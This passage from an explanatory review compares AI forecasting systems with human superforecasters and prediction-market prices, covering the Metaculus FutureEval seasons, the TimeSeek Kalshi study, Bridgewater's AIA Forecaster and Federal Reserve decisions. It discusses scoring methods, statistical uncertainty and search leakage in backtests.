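where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that happened. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or −29. If it does not, they gave the right outcome 40% to the Pros' 20%, and they score +69. A team of bots that always gave the right outcome 49% when the Pros gave it 60% would average about −20. At an average of −1.25, the figures would be 59.3% and 60%.

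Logarithmic scores penalize confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If the Pros give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points. That one question would lower their average over 99 questions by 2.3 points.

### Six comparisons

Wilson published the latest comparison on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The Pros led by 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The summer interval in the table is estimated from that p-value.

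| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first four scores appear to get worse, but their intervals are wide, and all four include −15. Wilson points out that the bots' true score could have been −15 in all four seasons. A real decline would be odd, since Metaculus's own best bot went from GPT-4o to OpenAI's much stronger o3 over the same period. The bots may also have been improving no faster than the Pros, who can use AI too. According to de Neufville, top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis.

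The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to luck. The gap narrowed by almost 19 points, and the two intervals are far apart. Metaculus ran no comparison with the Pros in between, so it's unclear when the bots caught up.

Easier questions could explain part of the change. When the answer is fairly obvious, both teams give it a high probability, so the score is close to zero whichever team is better. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of scores across questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. The two teams agreed much more in spring 2026, either because the bots had improved or because the questions were easier. Probably both contributed, but the questions would have to be very much easier to explain a drop from 20 points to about one on their own.

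The change from spring to summer, by contrast, is no evidence of further progress (Wilson gives it a p-value of 0.784). Summer's gap was the smallest so far, but it was measured less precisely than spring's and is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the Pros a lead of about one point, with an interval from roughly −4 to +2. The best bots, working as a team, therefore perform close to the level of ten Pros on short-term questions like these. But 99 forecasts a season are too few to establish whether they are exactly level, since reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take more than 800 questions.

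The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions in spring, which is one sign that they still had some advantage. If each question were a coin toss, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

A forecaster can win more questions and still be less accurate. Suppose events have a true chance of 90%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 95%. The second wins nine questions in ten by 5.4 points each but loses the tenth by 69, so it averages about two points less per question. The Pros may have been a little overconfident in this way, or the bots may have had a few lucky wins. The average score is the right measure in either case, but a handful of questions had a large influence on it.

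### Numbers before events

In spring the bot team was ahead of the Pros on numeric questions and behind on the others.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 |

The 21 numeric questions have answers on a continuous scale, such as the average price of petrol in the United States in April. Wilson advises against relying much on these comparisons because the samples are small, and he gives no interval for the numeric score because the data were too irregular for the usual method. The pattern does match ForecastBench, where AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on data questions before they did on market questions. The near-tie in the overall score therefore combines a probable lead for the Pros on single events with a possible lead for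 the bots on quantities.

Metaculus's software could have helped the bots on numeric questions. It rejects any forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's stated range, so the bots escaped the penalty for their very worst numeric forecasts. This is roughly fair, because the website also prevents people from making such forecasts.

The other feature gave bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. Some questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, originally accepted any value. A bot could raise its score without knowing anything more about Airbus by putting all its probability on the whole numbers and none in between. Metaculus calls the resulting spiky curve a "porcupine distribution". A person drawing a curve on a screen could hardly produce one. Metaculus converted such questions to a different format when it discovered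 the trick.

### Teams and individuals

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and the bots individually on the questions they share, and the Pros look much stronger in that ranking. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Wilson reports that in summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Nearly all of the ten Pros beat the best bot, but as a team they only just beat a team of ten bots. This is probably because the Pros could read one another's forecasts, so each Pro's final forecast already contained some of the group's judgment. Each bot worked alone, so combining the bots brought in information that no single bot had. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while most teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

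Larger teams did worse. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the ten best bots had done in Q3 2024. Bots built on the same few models tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra bot in a large team adds little new information and a good deal of error.

The individual ranking is also noisier than the team comparison. With dozens of entrants, some finish too high or too low by luck. Places also depend on total points, so a bot that misses questions falls behind. Preseen-Chestnut, built by the forecasting company Preseen, answered 71 questions in spring and came 15th. On its average score it would have been fifth, ahead of half the Pros. The same bot can also rank very differently when two hundred questions are added or removed. A bot from another company, Mantic, came fourth among the bots over the whole season but 19th in the combined ranking on the Pros' 99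 questions.

### What makes a bot accurate

The model matters most clearly when everything else stays the same. In spring Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with one prompt of about 30 lines and a different language model, or occasionally a different search tool, in each. Every bot searched for news, made five forecasts and combined them. The bots' scores against one another showed that:

- GPT-5.1 did best, with an average of 11.3 points, but its lead over Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and the older o3 was within the margin of error.
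- More reasoning helped. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting won all eight times. For GPT-5.1 the difference was 11.3 points against 4.6.
- The search tool made little difference. Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching, and the two best, Perplexity and AskNews, scored 3.5 and 3.2.

These simple bots used to be hard to beat. One of them won the bot tournament in early 2025, and another came second of 96 that spring. The best simple bot then fell to 14th of 134 in the autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, which covers 39 developers from the autumn season, concludes that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model. Metaculus's overview, *FutureEval*, estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress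 in the underlying models.

The simple bots also declined partly because the field nearly doubled and because outside developers could switch to a newer model during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Of the outside bots whose developers answered the spring survey, the ten best all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of those used GPT-5.4. The best simple bot used GPT-5.1.

The surveys also show what successful developers have in common, though this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* analyses the answers of 48 developers from spring 2026. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation with a bot's score, at 0.42, but no result was statistically significant after a correction for 33 tests. In the autumn, prize winners used an average of 1.7 sources of research, compared with one for the others.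 Among the winners, 86% combined several forecasts and 38% capped theirs to keep them away from 0% and 100%. Capping makes sense under a logarithmic score, because a bot that misreads one question and answers confidently can lose more points than it gains from a season of small improvements.

The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won in spring, says that it runs several kinds of research in parallel, including news searches and screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and then combines the forecasts from several runs. The best bot with public code, nostreambot, takes the median forecast of several companies' models and includes xAI's Grok because its errors differ from the others'. Hobbyists or students built seven of the ten best bots, so a bot can reach this level without a company behind it.

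Thorough reading is probably a large part of the advantage. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has a stake in the matter, writes that its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another to learn the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He also writes that bots cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and can be too sure of their reasoning.

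### The Metaculus Cup and Market Pulse

Press coverage has mostly followed a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. Bots can enter but, as *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* explains, they cannot win prizes. They have climbed quickly:

- In summer 2025, Mantic's bot came eighth of 549. It was the first bot to reach the top ten, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). The best bot in the previous Cup had come 25th.
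- In autumn 2025, Mantic came fourth, as *A Watershed Moment for Machine Prescience* (2026) reports.
- In spring 2026, a Preseen bot came third behind two people.
- On 20 August 2026, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points to the best person's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. A month earlier, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%.

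The third place and the 15% figure come from Scott Alexander's July 2026 essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. His November claim that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters also rested on the Cup. FutureEval provides fairly good evidence that they equal the best humans, but none that they beat them.

A high place in the Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison, partly because most entrants are amateurs and many answer only a few questions. In spring 2026 one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Mantic's eighth place of 549 in summer 2025 is still a good result, but it was closer to eighth among the fifty or so people who answered most of the questions.

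Luck also plays a larger part in the Cup. A Cup has about fifty or sixty questions, and a rank doesn't show the margin or its uncertainty. Midway through the summer Cup, two people and two bots from spring's top ten were in the top ten again, while Preseen-Chestnut, another of spring's leading bots, had fallen to 40th. Several bots enter each Cup and the news covers whichever did best, so the sequence of eighth, fourth and third shows how the luckiest good bot did each time. FutureEval picks its bots on one set of questions and tests them on another, which removes that kind of luck. De Neufville calls the Cup placings "exhibition results", although his company earned one of them.

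A Preseen bot recently beat every human entrant in Market Pulse, a smaller Metaculus contest with only financial questions. The humans it beat included MarcosO, one of the two people who stayed in the Cup's top ten from spring to summer. The format suits bots because entrants forecast groups of related numbers and have to keep updating them while the question is open. A bot can do this every hour, more often than a person with a job can. Bots can also win prizes, so their developers have more reason to try.

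One win in one contest could easily be luck, but it is consistent with the bots' lead on numeric questions in FutureEval. Alexander wrote in July that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart. If forced to guess, he would have said the bots were "very slightly better in finance" and people were very slightly better in everything else.

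## Kalshi markets followed from opening to close

ForecastBench and FutureEval score one forecast per question. But a prediction market's price changes as people trade, so an AI forecaster might beat it in the first week and lose to it in the last. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested this by having ten language models forecast the same Kalshi markets at five points between opening and close. A few models beat the price just after opening, and all ten lost badly just before the close. The evidence for the late losses is stronger than for the early wins, because the study's design favoured the models early on.

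### Ten models and 150 markets

The 150 yes-or-no markets closed between October 2025 and January 2026, with 30 each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and finance. Total trading ranged from $5,600 to $41 million per market, with a median of $35,000. The median market lasted 89 days.

Lee and colleagues recorded the price when each market was 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the way through its life. For the median market, the first point is about 21 hours after opening and the last is about 21 hours before closing. At each point, every model gave one probability with web search and one without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The prompts left out the price, so the models could not simply copy it as ForecastBench entries can.

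| Brier skill score against the price, with search | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |

The squared error of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 17% smaller than the market price's just after opening but 83% larger just before closing. Kimi K2 was the only other model to beat the price at any point, by just 0.011 at the first. Across all five points, every model did worse than the price. Claude came closest, at −0.068, and averaging its forecasts with Kimi K2.5's improved that to −0.041.

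Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but we can roughly estimate the uncertainty in the early win. Only 27% of the markets resolved yes, so a forecaster who gave every market 27% would have a Brier score of about 0.2. If the opening prices did about as well, Claude's +0.167 is an improvement of 0.033 in Brier score. If Claude typically differed from the price by 20 percentage points, the standard error of that improvement over 150 markets is about 0.015. The improvement would then be a little over two standard errors, which is weaker evidence than it would be for a model chosen in advance, because Claude was the best of ten. Asking about each market five times doesn't reduce the uncertainty much, because all five forecasts are scored against the same outcome.

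### Why a nearly certain price is hard to beat

The models' results varied as much with the price as with the market's age. When the price was between 40% and 60%, Claude's skill score was +0.301, and seven of the ten models beat the market. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, Claude scored −0.692 and the other models scored lower. Forecasters on ForecastBench also find mid-range prices easier to improve on.

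Some of this follows from how skill scores are calculated. A price of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a model with any relevant information should be able to beat it. If a market trades at 95% and that price is exactly right, its expected score is 0.0475. A model that answers 85% has an expected score of 0.0575, which is a skill score of −0.21. The same ten-point error on a true toss-up gives a skill score of only −0.04. Skill scores therefore magnify small errors on near-certain markets. In plain Brier points, Claude probably gained more per forecast on toss-ups (about 0.075) than it lost on near-certain markets (about 0.03).

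Language models also tend to be too cautious about near-certainties. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that shows models the current market price. The study reports that most models still gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that went on to happen. Meta's Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the market did.

More markets become nearly certain as they approach their close, so the patterns over time and by price are partly the same finding. Separating them would require comparing new toss-up markets with old ones, which TimeSeek does not do.

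Claude disagreed with the market price by more than 20 points in 303 forecasts. The outcome favoured Claude in 55 of the 68 disagreements on toss-ups (81%), but in only 16 of the 81 on near-certain markets (20%).

That 20% is better than it looks. When the market is above 90% or below 10%, a forecast more than 20 points away must give the unlikely outcome a higher probability than the market does. If the prices had been right, at most about eight of those 81 unlikely outcomes would have happened, but 16 did. Claude seems to have disagreed in the right direction but much too strongly. Its skill score in these cases was −0.72, close to the −0.75 that a forecaster would get by giving 60% to events that the market prices at 5% and that happen 20% of the time. However, one market can appear up to five times in the count, so the 16 successes could come from as few as four markets.

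### Topics and web search

With search, Claude beat the price in sports and macroeconomics and lost in the other three categories. All ten models lost in politics and finance.

| Category | Claude with search | Claude without search | Models that did better with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | +0.294 | −0.363 | 10 of 10 |
| Macroeconomics | +0.163 | −1.408 | 10 of 10 |
| Science and technology | −0.154 | −0.371 | 4 of 10 |
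| Politics | −0.379 | −0.272 | 3 of 10 |
| Finance | −0.609 | −0.681 | 5 of 10 |

Claude's wins in sports and macroeconomics depended entirely on search. Bookmakers' odds are widely available online, so Claude may have beaten a small Kalshi sports market partly by finding a better crowd forecast elsewhere. Economists' published forecasts could have helped in the same way with macroeconomic data.

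Search improved every model's overall score, by between 0.14 and 0.59, but it lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. The largest drop in any category was GPT-5.2's in politics, where it almost matched the market price without search, at −0.005, but scored −0.484 with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that political and financial markets depend more on information that public web searches do not reliably find. That would explain why search didn't help, but for GPT-5.2 to get so much worse, the pages it found must have misled it or made it too confident.

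Each category has only 30 markets, so a few surprising outcomes could reorder the table. Politics was also a weak category in *Prediction Arena* (2026), where six models traded on Kalshi and generally won less than half of their political contracts. But that win rate means little unless we also know what the models paid for the contracts.

### Are new markets easy to beat because they are thin?

Lee and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the early wins. Few people have traded in a new market, so its price may leave out public information that a model with web search can find. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument also implies an edge in such markets. But TimeSeek can't test this explanation, because it reports each market's total trading and not how much had taken place by each of the five points. A market's age can't stand in for that figure, because several other things also change as a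 market gets older.

The accuracy of a market price depends partly on the time left until the outcome. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices more than a month before the close were generally too near 50%, and political prices were too near 50% at nearly every stage. As a simplified illustration from a model fitted to the Kalshi trades, Le estimates that a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before the close has a true chance of about 83%. If that is right, someone with no news who answered 83% for every such contract would have a skill score of about +0.11 against the price. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and also found that prices became more accurate towards the close.

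Thin trading can't be the whole cause of this compression, because Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, even though it had nine times as many political trades as Kalshi in Le's data. Compression also can't explain all of TimeSeek's results. It should have made political prices easy to beat for most of a market's life, but every model did worse than the market on politics overall.

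The models may also have known things that early traders could not. Lee and colleagues kept only markets that closed after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the ten models, so that no model could have memorised an outcome. But many of the markets probably opened before that date. If a model trained on news up to September makes a forecast as of July, it can draw on two months of events that traders in July could not have known about. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tested 15 models on 208 questions from the platform Manifold, avoids this mismatch by comparing each model with the market price on that model's cutoff date.

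Search results that leak later information would have the same effect. TimeSeek relies on date filters, which El Lahib and colleagues found unreliable, and a leaked page helps most when the forecast date is long before the outcome. Without search, Claude's score just after opening was −0.022, so its early win depended on search. GPT-5.2 scored +0.125 without search, better than with it. Leaked pages can't explain that result, but training data from after the forecast date might. Both problems favour the models, so they cast doubt on the early wins and make the late losses more convincing.

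The 2024 US election is a better test of thin trading. Kalshi first listed election contracts a month before the vote, and those on the presidency drew more than $200 million. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) calculate that Kalshi's price for the national race had an average Brier score of 0.185 over that month, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for three statistical models based on polls. Six days before the vote, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House of Representatives seats, which drew only $236,000 in total. FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored 0.192 on those seats, compared with 0.241 for Kalshi, and Kalshi was more accurate in only four of the 24.

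All these contracts were new, but the price clearly lost only where little money was at stake. The House contracts were also days from resolution, so a distant outcome can't explain their errors. This supports the thin-market explanation, but only weakly, because the national race is a single event and Kalshi's traders could also consult the price on Polymarket, where it had been trading for months. Crane and Strumpf also caution that the House sample is too small to distinguish the effect of thin trading from a bad week.

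### Other markets and newer models

Prophet Arena tests models on live events, so neither later training data nor leaked pages can help them. Across 1,367 events that resolved by October 2025, it also found that several leading models were more accurate than the market price long before the outcome, but that the price overtook them as the outcome approached. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* attributes this change to traders reacting faster to breaking news. However, sports made up 76% of the events, and the models could see the price. When forecasts made in the last three hours were excluded, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

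Newer models have begun to beat market prices by small but measurable amounts. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events from July 2026 or earlier, made by 18 combinations of model and prompt. Five combinations beat the price: two using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one each using Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Their advantages ranged from 0.003 to 0.008 Brier points. The confidence intervals, which allow for repeated forecasts of the same event, only just excluded zero for two of the five. Eleven others were significantly worse than the price.

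These results aren't directly comparable with TimeSeek's, because Gu and colleagues build on Prophet Arena's method, which gives models the price. Gemini 3, which appears in both studies, was well behind the price in TimeSeek but level with it in the later study, where 81% of its forecasts were within five points of the price. But when the older models that Gu and colleagues examined differed from the price by 50 to 70 points, their forecasts were closer to the outcome than the price was only 16% to 34% of the time, depending on the group of models.

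*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, September 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without search or market prices. On the more recent half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the average rate of yes outcomes for every question would have scored about 0.216. The study doesn't compare the models with the market, so its seemingly gloomier results neither confirm nor contradict TimeSeek's finding that some models beat market prices early.

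Li and colleagues found that sports was among the Claude models' weaker categories, with scores of 0.195 to 0.208, but in TimeSeek it was the category where Claude did best against the market price. The two results are compatible, since Claude did worse than the sports prices in TimeSeek when it had no search. Li and colleagues also found that the Claude models were slightly less accurate on the most heavily traded third of markets than on the least traded third, possibly because the questions in the most heavily traded markets were harder. Without the prices, we can't tell whether the models had a larger advantage over the market in the least traded ones.

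## Bridgewater's forecaster, busy markets and interest-rate decisions

Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that heavily traded markets should be the hardest for an AI forecaster to beat. In 2025 the hedge fund Bridgewater tested its AIA Forecaster on prediction markets chosen for their trading volume. The system's forecasts were less accurate than the market price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. An AI system tied with the market in a 2026 Financial Times contest on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, which are among the most closely watched events in finance.

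### How the system makes a forecast

Bridgewater's report of November 2025, *AIA Forecaster*, describes three stages:

1. Ten agents, each a separate run of OpenAI's o3 model, research the question independently. An agent chooses its own searches, uses the results to choose the next ones, and ends with a probability and its reasoning.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, reads the ten sets of reasoning and picks out the disagreements. It runs more searches to resolve them, for example to check a disputed fact or find out how often similar events happen. If it then has high confidence in a new probability, the system uses that. Otherwise the system uses the average of the ten.
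3. A formula moves the result away from 50%.

The researchers also tried a supervisor that read the ten forecasts and gave its own without searching. It did worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

The formula is there because language models tend to be timid. One question asked whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle, then about 14 years old, would survive another month. o3 worked out that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then shaved its answer to 97% to allow for unknowns. The correction is

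corrected p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = √3, or about 1.73.

A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The correction raises these odds to the power 1.73, which gives odds of 4.34, or a probability of 81%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.035. If it does not, the error rises from 0.49 to 0.66. The correction therefore lowers the average error only if events that the system puts at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. It also makes any forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse.

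On one set of ForecastBench questions, a single agent scored 0.118, the average of ten agents scored 0.114, and the supervisor improved this to 0.1125. Adding the correction brought the full system's score to 0.1076, so the correction helped more than the supervisor did. The researchers took the correction's √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their own results, which reduces the risk that the improvement is due to chance patterns in the data.

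Newer models may not need the correction. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same type of formula to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and its Brier score got 1.7% worse. This agrees with Cassi's finding that current models are already well calibrated. Averaging ten runs still improved the score by 6.6%, and a new method improved it by 9.3%. In the new method, the forecaster answers several related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. A small trained model then reads all the reasoning and removes contradictions between the answers.

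### Level with superforecasters, behind the price

| Test | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters, 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| ForecastBench, market questions | 76 | 0.0753 | Superforecasters, 0.0740 | 0.43 |
| Liquid markets, backtest | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 | 0.06 |
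| Liquid markets, live | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 | not given |

The three ForecastBench results are consistent with the AI and the superforecasters being equally accurate, but they amount to a single comparison because they all use the superforecasters' only round. That round had 200 questions, so the larger sets must count several dates for the same question. The superforecasters were also predicting the future, while the AI was backtested.

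For a harder test, the researchers collected 322 prediction markets on politics, economics, finance and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, leaving out sports and weather. The system forecast each market on five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. Its skill score against the market price was −0.14, with a p-value of 0.06. That p-value assumes all 1,610 forecasts are independent, but the five forecasts for each market share an outcome, so the evidence that the price was better is weaker than the p-value implies.

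The AI's forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price 77% of the time, but the AI still had the worse score. As with the Pros and the bots, this pattern can be a sign of overconfidence, which is a risk for a system that pushes its probabilities toward 0% or 100%.

The term "liquid" also overstates how much trading some of these markets had. A market needed only 5,000 traded contracts to qualify, and a contract pays at most $1, so a market could qualify with less than $5,000 of trading. The benchmark therefore measures the AI against moderately busy markets, and the busiest ones are probably harder to beat.

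In the live test, the system forecast open markets every night for a week in August 2025, without access to prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed, and the system's score on them was better than the price's by 0.011. Its forecasts for markets still open typically differed from the price by about 23 points. If the same was true of the 64, the lead has a standard error of roughly 0.02 and could easily be chance. Search had a much clearer effect, since without it the system scored 0.36 on those markets, worse than answering 50% every time.

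### Why a losing forecast can improve the price

The researchers then looked for the mixture of forecast and price that would have had the lowest Brier score:

mixture = w × forecast + (1 − w) × price,

where w is between 0 and 1. On the liquid markets the best w was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. With a price of 60 cents and an AI forecast of 80%, for example, the mixture would be about 67%. It scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price and 0.126 for the AI. To keep the test fair, the researchers scored each question with a weight calculated from the others.

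The reason is the same one that makes an average hard to beat. For a weighted average of two forecasts,

error of mixture = w × AI's error + (1 − w) × price's error − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared difference between the AI's forecast and the price. Here the first two terms add up to 0.1156, so the mixture's score implies a D of about 0.044, or a typical disagreement of 21 points.

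Adding a little of the AI's forecast helps whenever D is larger than the gap between the two scores. If the AI's forecast had been the price plus random noise, its score would have been worse than the price's by exactly D, and the best weight for it would have been zero. Its score was actually worse by only 0.015, about a third of D, which means that the AI was often correcting an error when it disagreed with the price.

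This doesn't prove that the AI had found news that traders had missed. Le's analysis found that political prices are generally too close to 50%, and the AIA Forecaster pushes its forecasts away from 50%. Mixing the two could correct part of the bias in the prices without adding any information about particular events. A stricter test would correct the prices for this bias first, then check whether the best mix still gave the AI's forecasts any weight.

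On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the best weight on the AI was 0.87, and adding the market price made the forecasts slightly worse. But the system had already seen the price on those questions, and its score worsened from 0.075 to 0.085 without it.

*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that mixing had a similar benefit in a narrow type of market, where people bet on whether a company's executives will use a certain word on an earnings call.

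### Could leaks explain the gain?

The liquid-market result comes from a backtest, so some of the information the AI appeared to have may have come from leaked outcomes. The researchers blocked websites that often leaked and had a language model flag search results containing later information. They checked 502 results by hand and found 25 leaks, 16 of which the model had caught. They estimated from this that about 1.65% of all results leaked.

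They then measured how much the leaks mattered. Removing every flagged result changed a ForecastBench score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Scoring the system as if it had answered 50% on every question with five or more flags changed it to 0.1166. Both changes are small, but neither check accounts for leaks the model missed, and both used ForecastBench, not the liquid markets.

One of Bridgewater's runs shows how leaks can make a backtest misleading. With an open-weight OpenAI model in place of o3, the system scored 0.1076 on the liquid markets, which would have beaten the price. The researchers found that 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and called the result "a mirage".

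With o3, the mixture beat the price by about 0.005. If the AI knows the outcome and has a weight of one third, the mixture's squared error is a little less than half the price's. Leaks would therefore have had to reveal at least one outcome in thirteen to account for the whole gain. That seems unlikely if only 1.65% of search results leaked, but it's possible because ten agents search many times for each question.

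A newer study, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), avoids the problem by recording what four search services returned for 150 open Polymarket and Kalshi questions in September 2026, and having language models forecast from the saved results later. For 60 of the questions, the study also repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, using date filters. With results from the repeated searches, the Brier score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 0.224 to 0.137 on one service and 0.080 on another.

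With the clean results, every model was less accurate than the market. The price scored 0.176 on the 144 questions that had resolved, and five models scored between 0.208 and 0.244. Even a mixture of model forecasts and the price, weighted towards the price, did worse than the price alone.

This is a reason to doubt that Bridgewater's gain would appear in every live market, but the experiments differed. The models in ForecastGym could not choose their own searches and had no supervisor. With 144 questions, a gain as small as 0.005 could also easily disappear by chance.

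Tao and colleagues also examined why the models lost to the market. On standard sports bets the models came within 0.004 of it, and nearly all of the gap came from other subjects. Where they did much worse than the market, missing public information accounted for almost three times as much of the gap as misreading did. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000, while the market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Some misreadings were serious too. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, and every model had information that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three of them still put the probability between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

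### Federal Reserve decisions

Many people try to predict whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, will change its interest rate at its next meeting. Investors trade futures on the rate, and the exchange company CME's FedWatch tool converts the futures prices into probabilities. Prediction markets such as Kalshi cover the same decisions. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study in which Kalshi beat professional forecasters.

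In July 2026 Good Judgment described a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions. It was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls to stop the AI from using later knowledge. The newspaper concluded that the AI "at least does not perform worse" than the market. Its columnist Tim Harford likewise writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that AI systems do not beat the market on rate decisions but are no worse.

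The tie shows little about the AI's own judgment, because the system used the market's forecast. According to its own explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed FedWatch and Polymarket as its starting points. The Financial Times judged that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can have covered only about fourteen decisions, too few to detect a small advantage for either side.

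In ForecastGym, four models without access to market prices forecast a decision by Norway's central bank in September 2026. They all lowered their probability of a rate rise as they noted softer inflation. The market's probability rose, and the bank raised rates. This is only one decision, but it suggests why a developer might want an AI to look at the market first.

Good Judgment claims that its superforecasters do better than both the AI and the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The Fed cut again in October, but its chair, Jerome Powell, warned that a December cut was not a foregone conclusion, the asset manager Amundi (2025) reported. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) put the superforecasters at 99% for a December cut in the week of the meeting, and noted that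 the odds implied by futures had been lower until then. The company calculated that a cut would make its forecasters about twice as accurate as the futures and Polymarket over the year, and the Fed did cut.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest here too, and the December article directs readers to its paid monitoring tool. But some of the evidence comes from Joel Suss, a data journalist at the Financial Times. He found that superforecasters beat the futures market in 2023, in 2024 and in 2025 up to the time of writing, as quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises another article by Suss, which put their advantage at 30% on average for 2024–2025.

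Good Judgment's own comparison is broader. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski, who works for the company, compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.102, against Polymarket's 0.126, and were more accurate on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts. Karvetski gives no margin of error. The daily forecasts provide less evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would, because they all concern the same 25 outcomes.

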